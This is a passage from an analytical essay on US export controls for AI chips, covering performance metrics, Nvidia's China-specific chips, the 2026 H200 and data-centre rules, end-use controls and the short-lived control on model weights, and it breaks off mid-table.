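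Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) would be a bad measure for AI because it leaves out operations on the short numbers that AI developers mostly use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed these from the formula in 2006. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers but only 34 trillion on 64-bit ones. The right metric depends on which uses officials want to control, so they have to reconsider it when the dangerous uses change.

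The 2006 rule also moved Bulgaria from tier 3 to tier 1, the least restricted tier. BIS cited Bulgaria's stronger export controls and its membership of NATO and the main control regimes. The change took effect 120 days after the President reported it to Congress. Bulgarian buyers then qualified for a licence exception, and American officials no longer had to visit computers sold to Bulgaria.

### Visits after delivery

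Commerce made far fewer visits than the 1997 law required. By September 1999 it had completed 104 visits for computers exported in fiscal year 1998, about 27 per cent of the total, according to Johnson. Two-thirds of the machines it had not checked were in China.

China did not accept visits until June 1998, and then on strict terms. It did not have to grant American requests, a Chinese ministry would carry out any check, US staff could attend only by invitation, and no check could take place more than six months after the computer arrived. Chinese officials refused checks on computers shipped before the arrangement. Commerce also could not check 82 computers shipped later, because the exports had not followed the arrangement.

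Britain, Germany and France did not admit American inspectors either, but their own officials checked the computers and sent Washington the results. This was a reasonable way to respect their sovereignty, and it gave the United States more information than it got from China.

Completed visits confirmed little more than that the computer was still in the building. Energy Department officials told GAO that a user could easily hide what a machine was doing, and that finding out would take experts with access to its internal data. Some export licences could require the buyer to open its logs, admit inspectors at short notice or accept remote monitoring. But Commerce officials said in 1998 that they no longer read logs, had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring, and that these checks were ultimately the exporter's job.

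### The interconnect limit of 2022

When BIS first controlled AI chips, in October 2022, it tried to deal with clusters directly. A chip needed a licence for China only if it had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips. Developers train a large model by dividing the work among thousands of chips, which must keep sending each other partial results, so a chip with slow links is less useful to them, however fast it computes.

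Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. The company soon offered Chinese customers the A800, the same processor with its link speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, and later the H800, a similarly modified version of the H100. Both were legal to sell without a licence.

The slower links made Chinese developers somewhat less efficient, but losing the chips would have set them back much more. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, later reported training its V3 model, among the best openly available at the time, on 2,048 H800s with an aggregate TPP of about 32 million. Its engineers had worked hard to reduce the traffic between chips.

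In October 2023 BIS dropped the interconnect condition. A TPP of 4,800 was now enough by itself to bring a data centre chip under control, so the controls now covered the A800 and H800. With this threshold alone, companies could have avoided the controls by making smaller chips and selling more of them.

### Performance density

BIS closed that route with a second measure:

performance density = TPP / applicable die area in square millimetres

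The die is the piece of silicon that holds the chip's circuits. BIS counts only the area made with three-dimensional transistors, so a designer cannot lower the figure by adding silicon with older, flat transistors.

If a designer cut an H100 into four equal parts and sold each as a separate chip, each would have a TPP of about 3,900, below the 4,800 threshold, and a buyer could put four of them back together. But each part would still be controlled, because it would have the same performance density as the original, about 19 TPP per square millimetre, and BIS controls any data centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.

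The October 2023 rule also created a middle band for weaker data centre chips. It covered chips with a TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 to 5.92. Exporters could send these to China if they gave BIS 25 days' notice and BIS did not object. This was much like the 10-day notice of 1997.

Nvidia again designed chips to fit. The figures below follow from its published specifications.

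| Chip | TPP | Interconnect (GB per second) | Density | October 2022 limits | October 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Outside | Controlled |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 19 | Controlled | Controlled |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 19 | Outside | Controlled |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Outside | Outside |
| L20 | 1,912 | none | 3.1 | Outside | Outside |
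| L2 | 1,544 | none | 5.2 | Outside | Outside |

The H20 has a die as large as the H100's, but Nvidia disabled most of its computing power, which lowered both the TPP and the density. It kept fast links and received faster memory than the original H100. It was therefore weak for training but good for running finished models, which depends heavily on how quickly a chip can read its memory. The density measure stopped companies from splitting chips, but it did not restrict the H20, because it did not account for memory.

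BIS told Nvidia in April 2025 that it needed a licence for the H20. According to Business Standard's *Nvidia resumes production of AI chips for sale in China*, the Commerce Department reversed the halt on sales in August. The Chinese government then discouraged companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia ended production.

### The January 2026 rule for China

A rule BIS published on 15 January 2026 added a limit on memory bandwidth. BIS reviews an application case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Other chips still face a presumption of denial. The limits appear to have been set to fit products already on sale. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900 and memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second, is just within them. Nvidia's H200, which has the same computing power as the H100, is well within them, while the newer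 B200 exceeds both.

The TPP limit is more than four times the threshold of 4,800 at which controls begin. In the 1990s officials justified such increases by arguing that they could no longer control the older machines. BIS made no such claim in 2026, when Nvidia and AMD still controlled supply. Its stated aim was to keep China's computing capability from exceeding that of the United States, so it judged the chips against what American customers could buy rather than against any particular military use.

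The exporter must make nine certifications to qualify for case-by-case review. The last column is an assessment of how far officials can check each one before shipment.

| Subject | What the exporter certifies or supplies | Can officials check it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Product | TPP, memory bandwidth and capacity, interconnect bandwidth, peak power, changes since launch, and units shipped to US customers | Yes |
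| Supply | Exports will not delay US orders or take foundry capacity from similar or better chips for US users | Partly |
| Volume | TPP exported to China and Macau is at most 50 per cent of that shipped to US customers for the same product | Yes, from sales records |
| Use and users | No military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological use, and no prohibited party in the deal or using the chips remotely | Mostly through intelligence and the buyer's statements |
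| Customer checks | The buyer's procedures for keeping out prohibited remote users | The document, but not whether the buyer follows it |
| Remote users | A list of intended cloud customers in, or with parents in, China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela | Partly |
| Cloud services | The operator will not pass on model weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission, or give prohibited parties access to algorithms trained on them | No, because it concerns future conduct |
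| Security | A description of the buyer's physical security | On paper, or by a visit |
| Testing | An independent US laboratory will review every shipment | Yes |

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. It must have no stake in the exporter or buyer, and must not be controlled by companies from Macau or the arms-embargoed countries. It may test a sample that it picks itself, and must confirm that the chips do not exceed the declared figures. This test can catch an exporter shipping a faster chip under the H200's name. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that testing would verify the product's "performance and security", but the duties it set for laboratories cover only performance.

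Because the chips must be tested in the United States, H200s that TSMC makes in Taiwan have to enter the country before they go to China. President Trump announced in December 2025 that the government would take a 25 per cent fee on these sales, according to JD Supra. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that higher tariffs on chips with the same performance thresholds came with the rule. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) says that chips sent to China directly from another country still face a presumption of denial. A laboratory in Taiwan could measure a chip's speed just as well, so the United States probably requires domestic testing partly to collect the tariff.

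China can receive half as many units of a product as American customers have bought since its launch. If they have bought 800,000, the limit is 400,000. BIS states the limit in TPP, but counting chips gives nearly the same answer because the limit compares sales of the same product. The limit discourages special versions for China, because a chip with no American sales has an allowance of zero. BIS said in its summary that the chips must have been on sale in the United States when it published the rule, although the operative paragraphs contain no such date. Each eligible product has a separate allowance, so the limit does not cap China's total computing power.

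The supply certification is much harder to judge. Nvidia makes the H200 and its newer chips on closely related production lines at TSMC, where capacity is scarce. Selling existing stock doesn't reduce the supply for American buyers, but making more H200s could. To check the certification, an official would have to know what TSMC would have made instead.

The new policy applies only to buyers located in China and Macau. If Alibaba wants H200s for a data centre in Hangzhou, BIS reviews the application case by case, whereas it presumes denial for an Alibaba data centre in Frankfurt. This prevents Chinese companies from using allied countries to get around the controls, but the chip is equally capable in both places, and American officials could inspect the German site far more easily.

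### What reached China

In February 2026 Nvidia reported its first licence, for a small number of H200s, but had earned no revenue from it, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*. In March Nvidia said it had approvals for many customers and was restarting production. By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com, to buy up to 75,000 chips each. Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reported that none of the chips had arrived, partly because Beijing had advised companies to hold back.

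Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed products from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November, Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping these products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

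By then, several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express's *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Those numbers are hard to reconcile with the reported sales. Even at $10,000 each, well below the usual price, 600,000 chips would be worth $6 billion, so Nvidia must have booked most of them in another quarter or not yet sold them.

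The Hong Kong stock is another example of how little outsiders can check. The EAR treat Hong Kong as part of China, so if exporters sent all 600,000 chips there under the January rule, American customers must have bought at least 1.2 million H200s. Only Nvidia and BIS can check whether they did, because the company does not publish unit sales.

The Chinese government, which wants its companies to buy domestic chips, has limited these imports more than the American conditions have. So few chips have been delivered that there is hardly any evidence yet on whether Chinese buyers would keep the promises about remote users and model weights.

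### One chip and 75,000 chips

Officials can check a chip's specification before shipment, but the specification does not show how many chips the buyer will combine. An order of 75,000 H200s has an aggregate TPP of about 1.2 billion, about 50 per cent more than the Diffusion Rule would have allowed all the ordinary licensed buyers in a country such as Poland over three years. Each chip in that order passes the same test as a single chip in a university laboratory. Exporters must report interconnect bandwidth, but BIS does not limit it, so the rule has no replacement for the 2022 attempt to make chips harder to combine. The 75,000 ceiling and the 50 per cent rule limit quantity, but neither depends on the size of the system the buyer intends to build.

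The experience of the 1990s does not fully apply to AI chips. In 2000, anyone could buy the parts for a cluster from thousands of shops. The leading AI chips are designed by only a few companies, and a large cluster of them needs a building with its own substantial power supply. By the Stanford study's criteria, AI chips are hard to control because they are small and sell in the hundreds of thousands, but easier because they are expensive and have few original suppliers. Resellers and cloud companies reduce the advantage of having few suppliers, because the manufacturer may not know where its chips are after two sales.

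A licence application can describe the planned cluster, but officials cannot test the cluster before the chips are exported, because the buyer builds it after delivery and can change it later.

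## Tests based on weapons use and restricted users

A company in Germany can buy 1,000 H200s without a licence and connect them however it likes, unless someone in the transaction knows of a forbidden use or user. Part 744 of the EAR lists those uses and users. It applies in addition to the rules on countries and chip performance, so allies that are exempt from those rules can still fall under it, as can the listed buyers in the UAE, such as Core42.

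### Weapons, armies and supercomputers

BIS's *Control Policy* (2024) sets out Part 744, which includes weapons-programme controls that are much older than AI chips. These controls all depend on the exporter's knowledge, which includes awareness that something is highly probable.

| Control | What the exporter must know | Does it cover sales to close allies? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear (§ 744.2) | The item will be used, directly or indirectly, for nuclear explosives or for certain other nuclear work, such as enrichment. | Not to a list of partners that includes Germany and Japan |
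| Missiles (§ 744.3) | The item will be used for rockets or drones with a range of at least 300 km in or by a D:4 country, or for any that will deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. | Yes, for delivery of such weapons, but not for the nuclear programmes of NATO's nuclear powers |
| Chemical and biological (§ 744.4) | The item will be used to develop, make, stockpile or use such weapons. | Yes |
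| Military (§ 744.21) | The item is for a military use or user in China or another listed country. | Only if the item is really meant for one of those countries |
| Military intelligence (§ 744.22) | The item is meant, even partly, for the military intelligence services of China, Russia or another listed country. | Only if one of those services is the real user |
| Supercomputers (§ 744.23) | The item will help to build or run a supercomputer in a country that the control covers. | No |

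The missile control also requires a licence when an exporter knows that an item will go into a rocket in a D:4 country but cannot find out the rocket's range. The other weapons controls have no such provision, so an exporter who has checked honestly and found no sign of a prohibited use can ship.

For China, the military control covers only listed goods. It adds little for the most advanced chips, which need a licence for export to China whoever the buyer is. It also defines military use mainly as activities involving military equipment, such as making or maintaining a weapon. That definition fits a processor in a radar set better than a language model that summarises reports for a general's staff.

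The supercomputer control applies when an exporter knows that a supercomputer is in a covered location, even if the exporter knows of no weapons use. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 quadrillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers, or 200 quadrillion on 32-bit numbers, in a space of no more than 41,600 cubic feet. About 3,000 H100s reach either figure. When BIS introduced the control in October 2022, it said that China was using such machines to improve calculations for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles and to analyse battlefield effects. According to Mondaq, the 2023 revision covers shipments to the D groups, except places that are also in A:5 or A:6, so it does not cover a supercomputer in Stuttgart.

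### The May 2025 statement on AI training

On 13 May 2025, the day it gave up enforcing the Diffusion Rule, BIS published a policy statement on chips used to train AI models. It warned that such training could support weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence in D:5 countries and Macau, and that Part 744 might require a licence in these situations:

- An exporter sells advanced chips to a foreign cloud provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train models for a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau.
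- A cloud provider that already has the chips starts to train models for such a company.
- An American helps with the training, for instance under a service contract.

In each case, the requirement depended on knowledge that the finished model would serve a weapons programme or military intelligence. BIS was interpreting the existing controls, so the statement did not forbid training a chatbot in a Malaysian data centre for a Chinese company.

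That condition made the statement very hard to enforce. The Malaysian operator sees the size of the job and perhaps the customer's name, and the company that sold it the chips sees less. Even the customer may not know how the model will be used, because a general-purpose model has no fixed use, and the army that eventually uses it may have had nothing to do with its training.

Chinese companies continued to rent computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips as BIS tightened its controls on China, and that data centres there served Chinese customers. It adds that smuggling made little sense when renting appeared to be legal.

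### Who is served, and how much

The November 2026 rule requires a licence regardless of the chips' purpose. Under the new § 744.24, an exporter needs one if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies based in D:5 countries or Macau. Katten stresses in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that this applies to data centres in allied countries too. No licence exception is available, and BIS reviews applications case by case.

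BIS still justifies the control by the danger of weapons, but under the new rule the exporter has to know only about the computing power and the customer. Instead of predicting what a model would do in a few years, as the May 2025 statement would have required, a lawyer needs to know who owns the customer and how large the customer's contract is, which are ordinary commercial facts.

The new question is easier to answer, but it gives different results. A Chinese hospital chain that rents 1,000 H100s in Denmark to read X-rays now triggers the licence requirement, while a front company for a Chinese missile institute that rents 500 needs a licence only if someone knows enough for the missile or military controls to apply. BIS could still tell the supplier directly that it needs a licence, but BIS would first have to spot the risk.

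Twelve million TPP is small for a commercial data centre, and WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low". The 758 H100s needed to exceed it draw roughly 1 megawatt with cooling, whereas BIS's May 2025 guidance had directed exporters' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts. By the National Law Review's count, 334 B200s or four of Nvidia's 72-chip GB300 racks would also exceed it.

Even so, a patient customer can train a large model below the limit. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours. At the same efficiency, 757 H100s would finish that run in about five months. The limit would slow a company trying to repeat V3 and seriously obstruct one trying to train a model many times larger.

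The threshold measures capacity, regardless of how long it is rented. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s for a weekend (48,000 chip-hours) exceeds the limit, while one that rents 700 for three years (about 18 million chip-hours) does not.

It is also unclear whether the limit applies to each restricted company or to all of them combined. WilmerHale describes the total as the access that all restricted companies receive at a data centre, whereas Katten refers to access by "a" company. Ten Chinese start-ups that each rent 100 H100s at the same data centre would exceed the limit on WilmerHale's reading but not on Katten's, so a careful operator would count their use together.

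### Linked data centres

An operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting one customer's work between its sites. BIS counts "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as networked facilities that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. Five hundred H100s in Oslo and 500 in Stockholm count as 1,000 if one system assigns work to both.

A customer can still get around the threshold by renting from several unrelated companies. If a Chinese developer rents 700 H100s from each of five operators with unconnected systems, each operator is below the threshold, but the developer has 3,500 chips. It could not easily train one large model on all of them, because data would move too slowly between sites, but it could run separate experiments at each site or use all five to serve a finished model to customers. No operator would know about the other contracts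 unless the developer disclosed them.

Data centres in the United States are outside the control because, according to the National Law Review's reading of the rule's wording, chips installed there have not been exported. A Shenzhen company could therefore rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering § 744.24. Renting them from the same American operator in Frankfurt would trigger it, because the rule has no exception for American operators abroad. One reason to treat the Virginia site more leniently is that American officials can inspect it and serve a court order on its operator. But the location of the training run matters very little if the danger is a model that a foreign army will later use.

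### Customers behind the customer

The rule covers computing power provided "to or for" a restricted company. According to Holland & Knight, the preamble applies this wording to a data centre with an unrestricted customer if that customer trains AI models for a D:5 company, helps train them, or provides models to one.

Suppose a French software company rents 1,000 H100s in Norway to train a model for a company in Hangzhou. This is a substitute for the Hangzhou company renting the chips itself, so it makes sense to treat it the same way. Suppose instead that the French company trains its own model and sells access to thousands of businesses, one of which is a Chinese retailer. Read literally, the preamble covers this too, because the French company is providing a model to a D:5 company. BIS seems unlikely to intend to require a licence for every European developer with a Chinese subscriber.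 A sensible limit would count only the computing power used for the restricted company, and BIS could clarify this after the comment period.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns in *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) that operators' existing contracts may not give them the right to ask about their customers' customers. For example, a Norwegian operator may have agreed in 2025 never to look at what a French customer runs.

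BIS applies similar wording in an older control, § 744.23, to a restricted company that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. The two controls overlap oddly. The table is for a data centre in an allied country with a single Chinese customer.

| H100s in the data centre | H100s rented to the Chinese company | New control: over 12 million TPP? | Older control, as BIS reads it: over half? |
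|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 400 | No (6.3 million) | Yes; licence, with denial presumed |
| 1,500 | 900 | Yes (14.2 million); licence, case by case | Yes; licence, with denial presumed |
| 10,000 | 700 | No (11.1 million) | No |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | Yes (31.7 million); licence, case by case | No |

The customer with 400 chips faces a stricter standard than the one with 2,000 because its supplier is small. A data centre that depends on one Chinese customer may well be a front for it, which would explain some of the difference. But this reading is hard to find in the older text. The Bureau of Industry and Security's example there is a cloud provider located abroad but headquartered in China, which does not cover a Chinese customer of another company's cloud.

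### Changes of use and the February deadline

A data centre can become subject to the control years after it buys its chips. Suppose a Dutch operator buys 2,000 H100s for local hospitals, loses some of its customers, and rents 1,000 of the chips to a games company in Shanghai. Because BIS treats a change of use as a transfer, the operator needs a licence before it starts the service. A bank that repossessed the servers and rented them out in the same way would also need a licence.

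Under the de minimis rules, foreign-made goods usually fall outside the EAR if controlled American parts make up only a small share of their value. BIS does not let anyone who has reason to know of the restricted use rely on these rules, so they cannot avoid the controls by building the chips into a foreign product.

Data centres that already served restricted companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence if they want to continue. BIS says that those without one "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify the prohibition that these licences would lift, so it is unclear whether an operator that continues without one is breaking the law or only risking its future supplies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that the rule is unclear about which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days.

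Legal 500 raises the more practical problem that nobody knows what happens to an operator that applies in time but has no answer by the deadline. It would have to either cut off a paying customer, perhaps in breach of contract, or continue the service without knowing whether that is allowed. BIS could remove much of the uncertainty by letting operators continue while it considers their applications.

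### The exemption for recommender systems

A data centre may provide any amount of computing power to a Chinese company without a licence under the new control if the company uses it only for a "commercial recommender system" and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. Such a system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content to users. WilmerHale notes that the definition excludes anything designed or used to generate new content.

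The exemption protects a large and mostly harmless business. Chinese shopping and video companies need many chips to choose what to show their customers abroad. Forbidding this would cost data centres in allied countries a lot of revenue for little gain in security. BIS says that recommender systems "do not pose the same national security threat" as other uses. That is a fair judgement about nuclear weapons. BIS also lists disinformation among the dangers, and there the judgement is less obviously right, because a social media recommender determines which posts millions of people see.

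Officials can easily apply the word "exclusively" to a contract, but it is hard to apply to a machine because the same processors that rank videos can train a language model, and the operator can change the workload within hours. The definition also sets no limit on size, so a company could have 50,000 H100s for recommendations, far more computing power than it would need to train a model like V3. Training such a model on them would require a licence, but BIS would learn of it only if someone reported it. A growing number of uses also fall into a grey area. For example, a shopping site that uses a language model to write a sentence explaining each suggestion is generating content, so it appears to lose the exemption, although the risk has hardly changed.

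### Measuring added weapons capability

BIS might do better to judge each shipment by how much it would add to a buyer's ability to make weapons. Officials would have to compare what the buyer could do with and without the chips. Without them, the buyer might still have older, Chinese or rented processors, or a model that someone else has published. Officials would also have to estimate how much the chips would help in training a model, how much the model would add to a person's skill, and how much that skill would help in making a working weapon. GAO complained in 1998 that the government had worked this out only for nuclear weapons. That case was easier because nuclear designers used their computers for known calculations.

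*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a rare experiment on one of these steps. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI assistance or only the internet. Their tasks together resembled the process of producing a virus from its genetic code. The main measure was how many people completed the whole sequence. With AI, 4 of 77 people (5.2 per cent) did, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) without it.

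That result does not show that AI is useless to a would-be weapon maker, because so few people finished in either group that the trial could not have detected a moderate effect. By a rough calculation, the data are consistent with AI having doubled the completion rate. The AI group also did somewhat better at four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no benefit.

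These figures would be of little use to a licensing officer even if they were more precise. The participants used models from mid-2025, which newer ones had replaced by the time the results came out. They were novices, whereas the states that worry BIS employ trained virologists and weapons engineers, who might gain much less from AI or, with a better model, much more. The trial also compared people with and without a finished model, so it did not measure how much less capable that model would have been if its developer had been refused 10,000 chips. Running a similar trial for each weapon and type of buyer would take far longer than any exporter could wait for a licence.

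The trial does suggest that a high score on a written biology test is poor evidence that a model can help someone carry out the work, so officials should be wary of using such scores to measure weapons risk.

### Military use of ordinary AI models

Evidence from 2026 suggests that armies can use AI models made for the general public. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that American forces had used Claude, Anthropic's commercial model, in the operation that captured Venezuela's president. If armies can also use Chinese commercial models, a licensing officer who looks for a military training project will usually find none, because the developer trained the model for general use.

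In January 2026 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Secretary that Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek train its models more efficiently, and that China's military later used those models. According to Reuters, he acknowledged that there was no public sign of military use when Nvidia gave the help. Nvidia replied that China had more than enough domestic chips for its military. Moolenaar is a leading critic of chip sales to China, and the public evidence for his claim is limited. But if he is right, a knowledge test would have allowed the help, since Nvidia treated DeepSeek as an ordinary commercial customer.

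DeepSeek also published V3 for anyone to download. An army needs no contract with the company to use it, and one server with eight H200s has enough memory to run it. That server has about 1 per cent of the computing power at which the data centre control begins. The control can make it harder for Chinese companies to develop better models, but it can do almost nothing about who uses the models they have already released.

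### What a promise is worth

When sellers and officials cannot measure weapons capability, they often ask the buyer to promise that it has no military purpose. The January 2026 rule requires exporters of H200s to China to certify this. Inspectors cannot verify such a promise by looking at the chips, because a rack of H200s looks the same whether it is predicting the weather or guiding missiles. A centrifuge part in the wrong building, by contrast, is evidence of a nuclear programme. Buyers may also be unable to keep these promises. China's 2017 intelligence law obliges organisations to support state intelligence work, so a Chinese company could sign in good faith and later receive an order it cannot refuse.

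Buyers' promises can be useful even if some are broken, because a false statement to BIS is itself an offence. ECRA allows up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for a wilful violation. If officials discover military work on the chips, a signed promise is evidence that the buyer knew it was forbidden. Without it, they would have to prove this another way. They can also revoke the licence, which needs much less proof than a prosecution, and stop deliveries that have not yet left.

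A large cloud company that orders new chips every year has a lot to lose by breaking a commitment about their use, while a shell company set up for one order can disappear with the servers. A statement of intention is also hard to prove false, because the buyer can say its plans changed. A condition that forbids military use throughout the life of the chips removes that excuse, because any military use breaches it. BIS should prefer such conditions wherever it issues a licence.

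BIS does not issue a licence for most sales to allies, so a German company that buys H200s for its own use has none to revoke. Sellers must now warn buyers about later changes of use, which at least makes it harder for a buyer to plead ignorance. If the buyer ignores the warning and has no assets in the United States, BIS can put it on the Entity List and cut off its future supplies, but the company will still have the chips.

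## Tests based on frontier AI capability

Officials can assess what a buyer could build with the chips, regardless of the buyer's purpose. They would have to judge whether the chips would let a developer train a frontier model, meaning one about as capable as the best in the world. BIS tried a version of this in the AI Diffusion Rule, which included a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models.

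### The control on model weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without its developer's help. In January 2025, BIS added entry 4E091 to its control list, covering the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* explains that closed models are those whose weights are not publicly available. President Biden had already used the 10^26 figure in an October 2023 executive order that required developers to report their largest training runs.

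BIS wanted to control dangerous abilities, such as helping non-experts make weapons, but exporters cannot identify these abilities by inspecting a model's weights. BIS therefore chose training computation as "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance, according to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025).

Exporters would have needed a licence to send these model weights anywhere in the world. BIS would have applied a presumption of denial to any recipient with its headquarters or ultimate parent outside the United States and the 18 listed partners.

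A new foreign direct product rule extended the requirement to models trained abroad. It covered weights from any facility that ran on controlled chips based on American technology, even after someone trained the weights further on new data or compressed them. A company in Bangalore that had trained a closed model above the threshold on its own H100s would have needed an American licence to send the weights to a customer in Singapore. Gibson Dunn calls the scope "breathtaking" and doubts that all foreign developers would have learned of the American claim to control their models or accepted it.

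### Open models and a moving threshold

BIS did not control published weights. It also excluded closed models that were no better than the best published one, since a licence requirement would protect little if a buyer could download something equally good. The threshold was therefore meant to rise as open models improved. BIS could raise the figure of 10^26 by amending the regulation, but a note to the entry also adjusted the control automatically. In the text that AGORA reproduces, a developer would have applied the note in four steps:

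1. Find the most advanced published model, judged by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks" (standard tests of AI performance).
2. Estimate how many operations it takes to train a model that capable.
3. Count the operations used to train the closed model.
4. Treat the closed model as uncontrolled if its count is lower.

A developer that was unsure could ask BIS to confirm the answer.

The second step is difficult because the number of operations "needed" could mean what the most efficient developer used or what a typical developer would have used. DeepSeek published its R1 model a week after BIS released the rule, and R1 came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model on mathematics and programming. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, whose final training run took roughly 4 × 10^24 operations, based on the chip-hours the company reported. That is a twenty-fifth of the threshold. Under the first reading,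 an open model like R1 leaves the threshold unchanged, even though it may match closed models trained with far more operations. Under the second, the threshold rises, but officials have to estimate the size of a training run that never happened.

The exclusion also meant that a developer could escape the control by publishing its model's weights. BIS would have presumed denial if an American company had applied to send closed weights to an Indian bank, but the company could have published the same weights for anyone to download, including the Chinese military. BIS had little choice about the exclusion, since the EAR do not generally apply to published technology. A control on weights therefore works only on developers that want to keep them secret, and those developers already have commercial reasons to guard them.

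### What allied developers could do

License Exception AIA, the exemption for the 18 listed partners, covered weights as well as chips. A German company could have received an American model's weights in Germany without a licence. It could also have kept them in its own data centre in Brazil, or anywhere outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, if the site met security standards that BIS set out in detail:

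- An accredited outside assessor had to certify the site's cybersecurity every year.
- The server rooms could have no windows, and the site needed either patrols around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes.
- The weights had to be on machines that held no other organisation's data.
- Staff with unescorted access had to be vetted, and former employees of the Chinese government, army or intelligence services were to be ruled out.
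- The operator had to limit how fast data could leave through each interface to what its legitimate purpose required.

BIS added a stricter condition on any interface through which someone could extract a model's weights within six months. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Sending that out over six months requires about 63 kilobytes a second, or roughly 10,000 English words a second. A popular chatbot produces far more than that across all its users, so nearly every large commercial service would have had to provide access only through a narrow, reviewed interface. An auditor can check that access is limited in this way before any weights arrive and again each year.

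BIS left allied developers free to build frontier models. A French company could have used AIA to buy any number of chips for France and trained any model on them. The frontier test applied only to its customers, because the AIA certificate barred it from renting out the chips to train such models for outsiders. BIS also added a red flag to its guidance for American cloud companies. If a customer from outside the listed places was training such a model, the provider was to find out whether the customer planned to export it. A provider that failed to find out might be aiding a violation.

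Validated end users, the vetted data centre companies that could build in other countries, faced a similar ban with two exceptions. They could run finished models for anyone, and they could fine-tune a frontier model using up to 25 per cent of the operations in its original training. For a model at the threshold, that allowed 2.5 × 10^25 operations, about six times as many as DeepSeek used in its final training run for V3. This limit was already generous in January 2025, when developers were beginning to get large improvements from training after a model's main run.

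### Removal in November 2026

Morrison Foerster notes that BIS never enforced the control on model weights before it removed entry 4E091 in November 2026. There is therefore no record of how BIS would have answered a classification request or whether a foreign developer would have applied for a licence.

*Throwing Away the Toaster*, a law firm's blog post in the National Law Review, pointed out soon after the May 2025 announcement that dropping the control reopened a gap, because the control had also been BIS's main tool against Chinese developers renting computing power. The November 2026 rule addresses that gap by testing the customer instead of the model.

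The two approaches restrict different customers. Suppose a data centre in Norway has two prospective tenants. An Indian developer wants 50,000 H100s to train a frontier model, and a Chinese biotechnology company wants 1,000 to train a modest one. Under the Diffusion Rule, the Norwegian operator would have needed BIS's permission to serve the Indian developer. The certificate alone would not have stopped it from serving the Chinese company, whose model would have been too small to be covered. Since November 2026, only the Chinese contract has required a licence.

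### How long 10^26 operations take

Before a shipment, officials cannot count the operations in a future training run, but they can work out how long the buyer's chips would need to reach a given number:

time = operations / (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice. It is below 100 per cent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Meta reported 38 to 43 per cent when it trained its Llama 3 models on thousands of H100s, so 40 per cent is a reasonable assumption for a well-run cluster. An H100 has a peak of about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a GB300 about 2,500 trillion.

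After accounting for utilisation, 50,000 H100s perform about 2 × 10^19 operations per second, so they would take about 5 million seconds, or 58 days, to perform 10^26 operations. The table applies the same calculation to quantities of chips that BIS has approved, or has used or considered as limits.

| Chips | Where the quantity comes from | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 757 H100s | Most that one restricted customer can rent without triggering the 2026 data centre control | 10.6 years |
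| 1,700 H100s | A year's purchases under the Diffusion Rule's exception for small buyers | 4.7 years |
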